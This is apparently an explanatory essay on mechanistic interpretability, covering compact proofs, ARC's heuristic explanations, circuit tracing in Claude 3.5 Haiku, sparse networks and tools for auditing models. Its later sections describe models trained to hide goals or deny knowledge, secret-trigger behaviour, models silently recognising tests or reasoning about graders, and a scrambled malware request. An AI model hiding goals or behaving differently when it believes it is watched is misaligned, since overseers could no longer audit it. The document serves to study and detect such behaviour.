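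The explanation also applies to parts of other networks. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the known addition circuit inside a network trained on a more complicated arithmetic task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric products in an image generator that draws the answer when given pictures of two numbers. Anyone who understands the circuit can recognise it in another network, which makes the explanation of that network much shorter.

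### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

One way to grade the several accounts of similar networks is by how much calculation each saves in a proof about its network. Anyone can prove that the addition network is accurate by running it on all 12,769 pairs, which takes no insight. Someone who understands the network should be able to give a compact proof, which is a proof about a network's performance that is shorter than running the network on every input.

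*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks are right 99.92% of the time. They use attention, which takes a weighted average over a transformer's inputs. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so if the inputs are 5, 20, 30 and 31, then 31 gets about 77% of the weight and 30 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies what it attends to into its output, where 31 scores highest.

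Each proof has two parts. A general argument, which a person can read, shows that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. A computer then does the calculation for one network's weights. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, and the table gives average results for four of them.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
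| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of similar cases together | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | 2^21 | 28.3% |

At one operation a second, a person would need about 4.5 million years to do the first calculation and about 24 days to do the third. The second works because attention takes averages. If the network is right on the simpler inputs, it is also right on mixtures of them, so nobody needs to check the mixtures.

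As with a rate-distortion curve, a shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee. But the guarantee also depends on how good the explanation is. The third strategy uses the fact that some parts of the network barely respond to some inputs. Without that fact, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%. Gross and colleagues also used the same kind of proof on different networks, and the guarantee was usually better for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

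The main obstacle is that the networks differ from the tidy description in many small ways that follow no visible pattern. In practice these errors mostly cancel, so 100 independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10. But a proof has to cover the worst case, which is 100 unless there is a known reason why the errors cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified three parts of the attention mechanism separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up.

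Yip and colleagues ran into the same problem in the addition networks. The units' rectangles miss the true area by 3% to 5%, but the lowest error they could guarantee without trying every input was between 48% and 70%. People also have to write these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger models and tries to avoid it by building proofs from crosscoders, tools that automatically find patterns of activity shared between a network's layers.

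### Which length to compress

Compact proofs are relevant to a disagreement about what an explanation should be shorter than. Arguments about superintelligence mostly compare the explanation with the list of weights. In an online discussion among interpretability researchers, one participant doubted that length mattered much. He compared a network to a car and said he wanted a basic understanding of combustion engines rather than a shortened blueprint of every plate and cable.

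Another participant, drawing on the compact proofs, replied that the thing to compress is the complete record of running the network on all its data, not the list of weights. The addition network has 227,000 weights, but its record contains more than 1.6 billion multiplications in the middle layer alone. For a language model with a billion weights and two billion tokens of training text, the record would contain about 2 × 10^18 multiplications. The weights are already an extremely compact description of this record, but, like the rules of chess, they leave nearly all the calculation still to do.

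This is the better baseline for anyone who wants to predict a network's behaviour without running it, but the car enthusiast wants concepts, and a short proof may contain none that he would recognise. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues are more hopeful in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). They derive conditions under which restructuring a network into simpler parts, without changing what it computes, also yields explanations that are more concise and closer to human concepts. Whether large networks meet those conditions is a separate question.

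### Explanations that assume no hidden pattern

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact proofs project, concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the proofs in 2024, proposes assuming that there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out, and making a best guess on that basis, instead of proving that none exists. People already reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but a tenth is the natural guess because the digits have no known pattern. ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation. The idea goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

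ARC scores these explanations in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given those facts. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

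| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also that each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Given the last fact, one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. The final OR gate outputs TRUE if either half does, so the circuit always outputs TRUE. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but the best explanation doesn't have to be one in general.

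The score resembles Kolmogorov's two-part description and handles memorised facts sensibly. If a network has stored a telephone directory, a list of the entries is a good enough explanation, because no other explanation has a lower total. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection training used to find the network. By this standard, a complete explanation can be far too long to read.

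Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the approach to the network that picks the largest number. According to ARC, Wu's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved guarantees did, because they approximate the small errors instead of using their worst-case values. Unlike the guarantees, the estimates can be wrong, and someone can skew them by pointing out only the patterns that favour one conclusion. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) acknowledges that scoring by surprise would help to find good arguments but would not stop this kind of selection.

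### Stuck at 432 weights

In January 2026 ARC released a set of tiny networks as a challenge. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The first has ten weights and compares two numbers. ARC calculated from a few of its coefficients that it should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling it complete. ARC also thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights.

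The third network has 432 weights, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified what five of its 16 units do. One, for example, tracks the largest number before the latest one. These findings were enough to build a better network by hand, with 22 units and 99% accuracy. But they don't explain the trained network's accuracy, because most of its other units are densely connected and the small errors add up.

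Researchers have a good account of a network with 227,000 weights but an incomplete one of a network with 432. The comparison is a little unfair because ARC's standard is stricter than Nanda's, but it is further evidence that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. A simple task doesn't guarantee a good explanation either, since "find the second-largest" is as easy to state as clock arithmetic.

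The addition network shows that training can produce an algorithm that nobody designed but that people can read. The circumstances were favourable, though. The right answers follow a one-line rule, so none of the theorems about complexity ruled out a readable explanation, and the researchers could test their account on every possible input. Neither condition holds for most of what a language model does. Nanda and colleagues add that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks. ARC considers full understanding of its tiny networks practically a prerequisite for full understanding of language models, which can easily do the same tasks. Understanding only part of a language model does not require fully understanding those networks first.

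### Explanations for computers to read

ARC no longer expects people to read the explanations it is looking for. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how often the network behaves in a certain way, such as failing catastrophically. The benchmark is random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often the behavior occurs.

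Estimating the chance of a very rare event by counting how often it happens is impractical. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The combined chance is one in 10^18, so it would take around 10^18 runs to see one catastrophe, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each separately with about three million runs in all.

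The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a network's average output by computing statistics for each layer, such as means and correlations, from those of the layer before. For layers of n units, the squared error is on the order of 1/n^K after about n^(K+1) steps, where K determines how detailed the statistics are. Running the network once takes about n² steps, so sampling could use about n^(K−1) runs in the same time, with a squared error of about 1/n^(K−1). The new method's squared error is therefore smaller by a factor of about n, or roughly a thousand for layers of 1,000 units, ignoring constants.

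But random networks have learned nothing, and the method relies on the assumption that they contain no special structure. For trained networks, somebody has to find the structure and put it in a form that the estimator can use. In a 2026 account of its research, ARC suggests that the explanation of a system like AlphaZero might be a series of programs, from a short one that repeats the training to longer ones that run faster. It admits that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It also expects that the structure will sometimes be impossible to recover from the finished weights, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its behaviour. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms. If the plan worked, people would get a trustworthy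 estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, but they might be no closer to following the network's reasoning.

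## What has been traced inside a large language model

In March 2025 Anthropic published partial explanations of how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached particular answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model from October 2024 and is now several generations old. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents the case studies, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. Each explanation covers the choice of a single token after a particular prompt.

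### Building a readable copy

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers process the information at each token with many units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. A common theory is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

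Ameisen and colleagues get around this by building a copy of the model out of different parts:

1. They train a large set of new units, called features, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. Training minimises the reproduction error plus a penalty for activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token. The largest set for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They label features by reading the texts that activate them. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might make the model more likely to say "Austin".
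3. They put the features in place of the neurons and keep the attention layers.
4. For the prompt they want to study, they fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) at the original model's values. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output, they add a correction.

These corrections are the error nodes. If the neurons' output at some point is 5.0 and the features give 4.2, an error node supplies the missing 0.8. The error nodes guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the copy works in the same way. Without error nodes, the best copy of a smaller, 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test cases left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its influence shows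 how much the features have missed.

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t).

Here a(s) is the activity of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target t. A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to its target. The contributions to a target add up to its total input. To measure influence over several steps, Ameisen and colleagues convert the contributions into shares of each target's input, multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths. If the Texas features supplied 40% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplied half of the input to the answer, that path would have a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

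The result is a map called an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Researchers remove the parts with the least influence and group related features by hand. The table shows how much completeness is lost this way for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the important inputs that the remaining features account for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
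|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The trade-off resembles a rate-distortion curve. The first 27 nodes account for 58%, and the next 209 add only 29 percentage points.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found both in the graph:

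- features for Dallas activate features for Texas;
- features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital;
- the Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features;
- the Dallas features also raise the chance of "Austin" directly, which is the shortcut.

The graph describes a copy of the model, so the researchers tested it by changing activity in the original. They had settled the feature labels and groups before these tests. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

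They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Causal abstraction requires this kind of test, because under the simple account, changing the state should change the capital. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, but some of these needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit the mechanism less naturally.

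The explanation "It went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, helped by a direct association" is short, and it held up in these experiments. It leaves out how the weights store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but someone who only wants to know whether the model took the intermediate step doesn't need that detail.

People can also follow the main steps of Haiku's arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, one path works out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, while another estimates that the total is near 92. Together, these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The small network for clock arithmetic used a quite different method, rotating through angles.

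The last-digit path relies on features that respond to particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model can't skip this step. A feature activates when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose one feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because each makes 5. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so their weighted sums add up to the same total, and at least one of them must also pass the threshold. The feature would then also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

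When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The outline is right about the main routes but wrong about some details.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the rate for ordinary use could be higher or lower. They published only successes, and they say even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. A trained person can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and understand the whole in an hour or two, not counting follow-up experiments.

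Attention is one of the largest gaps in the method, which records what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but omits that the model found it by looking up what had followed "Aunt" the last time. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model picking the option marked as correct but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

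Error nodes can hide a mechanism completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capital letters in the request, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. When someone changes the copy and the original, the two still respond in much the same way one layer later, but the differences grow over later layers.

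Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is that the model's mechanisms are complex even when its answers are simple. They think only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe those mechanisms faithfully. They warn that their method would quite likely miss a computation that mattered for safety, so finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Newer models and a return to neurons

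Researchers have since filled some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes images as well as text, though human experts still had to derive the final circuits from the graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to do the labelling and grouping. The results were useful, but the test covered one model and 15 reference graphs, and the procedure did not account for how influence flowed between features.

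In the autumn of 2026, several researchers questioned whether a copy is needed at all. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that neurons looked tangled mainly because early networks had design faults and researchers had weak tools. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which could count as one job or three.

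In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy task. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

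Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" both when the input refers to the author of the fourth Gospel and when it refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

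Neurons have a practical advantage over features because they are part of the model itself, so no copy has to imitate them. But knowing what each part does is not enough to explain what the model does. Chess players, for example, know how every piece moves but still could not follow a 71-move win. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

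### Networks trained to be read

Developers could also train networks that are easier to interpret from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

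They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it still did the task well, holding each removed part at its average activity. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed those parts.

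One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there, which determines the closing mark.

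Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that stray open brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with too many. Both predictions were correct. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

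Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. To explain existing models, they have begun training sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at each layer, but the results are preliminary.

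Making a network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to read. The larger network takes slightly more bits to describe, because the description has to locate those weights among more possible positions. A longer description can therefore be easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

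### A terabyte and a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that this kind of research has the wrong goal. They point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model.

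The size of the model's file is a good argument against a paragraph that explains everything, though it gives only an upper bound on the model's complexity. It is a weak argument against the account of Dallas and Austin, which is short because it leaves out nearly everything else the model knows. Accounts like this covering all of the model's behaviour might well run to terabytes, but a person can use one without reading the rest.

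A model whose behaviour can be described briefly cannot necessarily be made smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller and more efficient. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long ago. But AlphaZero has a short, complete description that is too slow to replace the trained network. The inference is weaker still for partial explanations. "It passed through Texas" cannot replace any part of Haiku, so its brevity does not show that Haiku is larger than it needs to be. The sparse networks even suggest that a readable model may have to be less efficient.

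Their strongest objection is that compression loses rare cases. Much of a model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones. If a system handles a billion requests a day, an explanation that is right 99.99% of the time would be wrong 100,000 times a day. The malware request supports the objection, since the features failed on the kind of unusual input that an attacker would use.

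The bracket circuit is a partial answer. Gao and colleagues found the model's unusual failures because they understood how it handled the usual cases. This works when a rare failure comes from the same mechanism as ordinary behaviour. It would not work for a model with a separate response to a secret phrase, like the electronic lock with its single code, because understanding how the model normally behaves would not reveal that the phrase existed.

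Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and the parts they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns "roughly nonexistent". Work from 2026 makes that judgment look too harsh, at least for describing the parts of a network. But some of the main laboratories now share Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about complete explanation. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals. Anthropic's team described a similar shift in December 2026, in Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*.

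Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should try to understand AI systems by starting with their large-scale properties, just as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. This is a reasonable way to choose which details to leave out, but their objection to circuits applies here too. A pattern that tracks honesty in ordinary conversations may fail to do so in a rare one, and researchers would have to test for that, as they would with a circuit.

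### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture the opposite in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, or do well on inputs they haven't seen before, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the principle is true.

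The argument is that the world has regularities that make it compressible, and a network that generalises must have picked up some of them. Such a network therefore contains structure for researchers to find, while one that has only memorised its data may not. It is doubtful, though, that people can understand this structure just because it exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a zip file is compressed but doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents.

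They also require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's internal activity. The schoolbook method of carrying the one gives the right answer to 36 + 59, but it would be an unfaithful explanation of how Haiku computes it.

The clock-arithmetic network supports the principle. So does the bracket circuit, because people used it to predict failures they hadn't seen. Similar success with abilities that people lack, such as AlphaZero's strongest play, would be better support. ARC's network of 432 weights counts against the principle, because it still has no full explanation. Gao and colleagues mention that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would make the principle false.

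Waiting won't settle the dispute, because if researchers fail to explain a network, an optimist can say that they haven't looked long enough, or that the unexplained part is memorised and the principle doesn't cover it. In a fairer test, researchers would agree in advance on a network, a set of new inputs on which it does well, and how much time people may spend. They would then check whether people who had only the explanation could predict the network's answers and intermediate steps. Repeated failure on networks that clearly generalise would count heavily against the principle, and success on increasingly capable networks would support it.

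### When the search itself is hard

A readable circuit might exist but take too much computation to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search are intractable in the worst case for networks made only of MLP layers. Several remain intractable even when the circuit or some dimension of the network is small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

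A network of 1,000 units has 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible subsets of units. Checking whether one subset gives the right output on a single input takes one run of the network, but there are far too many subsets to try them all. If the circuit has to work on every input, even checking one candidate can be intractable, as with sufficient reasons.

Much of the difficulty comes from asking for the smallest circuit. Suppose a researcher starts with the whole network, removes one unit at a time, and puts a unit back whenever its removal changes the output on the chosen input. She keeps going through the remaining units until she can't remove any of them on its own without changing the output. For 1,000 units this takes at most about half a million runs, which is easy for a computer. The resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest one but may still be small enough to study. Adolfi,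 Vilas and Wareham likewise prove that some more modest searches are tractable and still useful.

Practical methods make similar compromises. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network. If the hardness results hold, no method this fast can always find the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes work toward automated searches with provable guarantees.

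Worst-case theorems concern the networks whose mechanisms are hardest to find, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces one. The circuits for clock arithmetic and quotation marks were not among these hard cases. But someone who wanted to hide a mechanism could try to build a network that makes it hard to find, and the theorems would then be relevant to that network.

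## Answering one question about a model without explaining all of it

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know only one thing about it, such as whether it pursues a goal that it hides from people. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit, and no theorem about complexity prevents a one-bit answer from being true. The theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang concern descriptions from which someone could work out everything a system does, and a yes-or-no answer is not such a description. If the developer also wants to know which goal, the answer is still short, because picking one from a list of a million takes about 20 bits.

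A coin toss answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so the developer needs evidence for the answer. A few recorded cases in which the model acts on the hidden goal may be enough to support a yes. A no requires more evidence because it is a claim about every situation the model could ever be in.

### A goal planted on purpose

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true goals, so nobody can tell how well a method for finding them works. Researchers therefore test these methods on models with a planted goal. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden goal by training it further on artificial documents. Other researchers, who did not know the goal, then tried to find it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind cite the experiment as a good test of whether people can understand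 what is going on inside a model, with the advantage that the right answer is known.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) calls exercises of this type auditing games. In each one, a model has knowledge or habits that it won't reveal when asked directly. In one set, 20 models play the word game Taboo, and each gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. Models in another set tailor their answers to a user of one gender but deny knowing the user's gender.

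If every model in these games has a secret, a searcher who always answers "yes" gets the one-bit question right every time, so the game has to include some clean models or ask what the secret is. Even then, planted secrets may be easier to find than real ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the extra training changes their models in only a few ways, while the training of a commercial model changes it in many ways.

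An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for what changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A developer normally has earlier versions, but an outside auditor may not.

### Asking questions about a model's activity

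At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation oracle is a copy of the model that researchers train to answer plain-language questions about activations from the original. The user types a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after some placeholder symbols. The program then adds the activations to the copy's own activity at the placeholders:

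h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here h is the copy's activity at a placeholder, v is the activation under study, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the formula shrinks v to a fifth of its length so that it doesn't overwhelm the copy.

Training requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three types:

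- questions about the instructions a model had received, for instance to talk like a pirate;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true;
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

The oracles could find some secrets even though none of their training examples came from models with secrets. In the Taboo game, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models that follow a secret instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered questions about the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time.

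These are improvements, but an oracle with a score of 21% is wrong nearly four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so a wrong answer looks like a right one. The oracles also don't show how they reached an answer. An auditor can use the answers as leads to check by other means.

Activations carry a great deal of information about the surrounding text, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it. Even a correct answer would then reveal nothing that a reader of the text couldn't have found. The Taboo test avoids this problem because the secret word never appears in the text. The same paper proposes several improvements, including better training conversations and using activations from several layers and tokens at once.

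The wording of a question can also affect the answer, even when the answer is one bit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to find out whether a model takes itself to be in a test or in real use. The researchers ask the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. Suppose it favours "evaluation" by three points when that word comes last and by one point when it comes first. The average is two points, and the order shifts each score by one point.

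### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activity

An oracle answers only the questions people think of asking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that needs no questions. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

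The description is a heavily compressed version of the activation. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, while a 600-character paragraph carries about 600 bits, at one bit per character of English. The description therefore has to omit most of the numbers' exact values, and it is trained to keep the information that helps most in rebuilding them.

A description that merely identifies an activation would be enough to rebuild it, but may not tell an auditor what they want to know. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sums up this objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the extreme case of a description that just repeats the text the model was reading. The second copy could process the same text and arrive at much the same activation, but the auditor would learn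 nothing.

In practice, the descriptions have been more useful than that. Anthropic used them to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings by independent methods. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bazzani and Mossing, the descriptions showed the model apparently reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In a benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using the alternatives, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

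Bazzani and Mossing tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using questions whose answers they knew. In one test, the model had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. It did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text for almost every phrasing of the question. The activations evidently held information that the model could not otherwise report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so there is less for this test to reveal in a stronger model.

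The researchers also tested whether a description could explain why the model had made a mistake. They gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right answer, then one with the square marking a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. A changed answer meant that the square had caused the mistake. A second model then tried to reach the same verdict from the description alone. Its accuracy rose for about the first fifth of training, then stopped improving, and none of the improvements to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Running the model with and without the square is a simpler and more reliable way to find out whether the square caused a mistake than reading the model's activations.

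### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements. Some are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) states that false claims of this kind do not become rarer during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that, during training, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gain unsupported details.

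That paper attributes part of the problem to how descriptions are scored. The ordinary score treats two descriptions alike if they lead to the same best guess at the activation, even when one leaves many more possibilities open. A score that models the whole range of activations compatible with a description slowed the growth of unsupported details in three families of models, without making the descriptions less useful.

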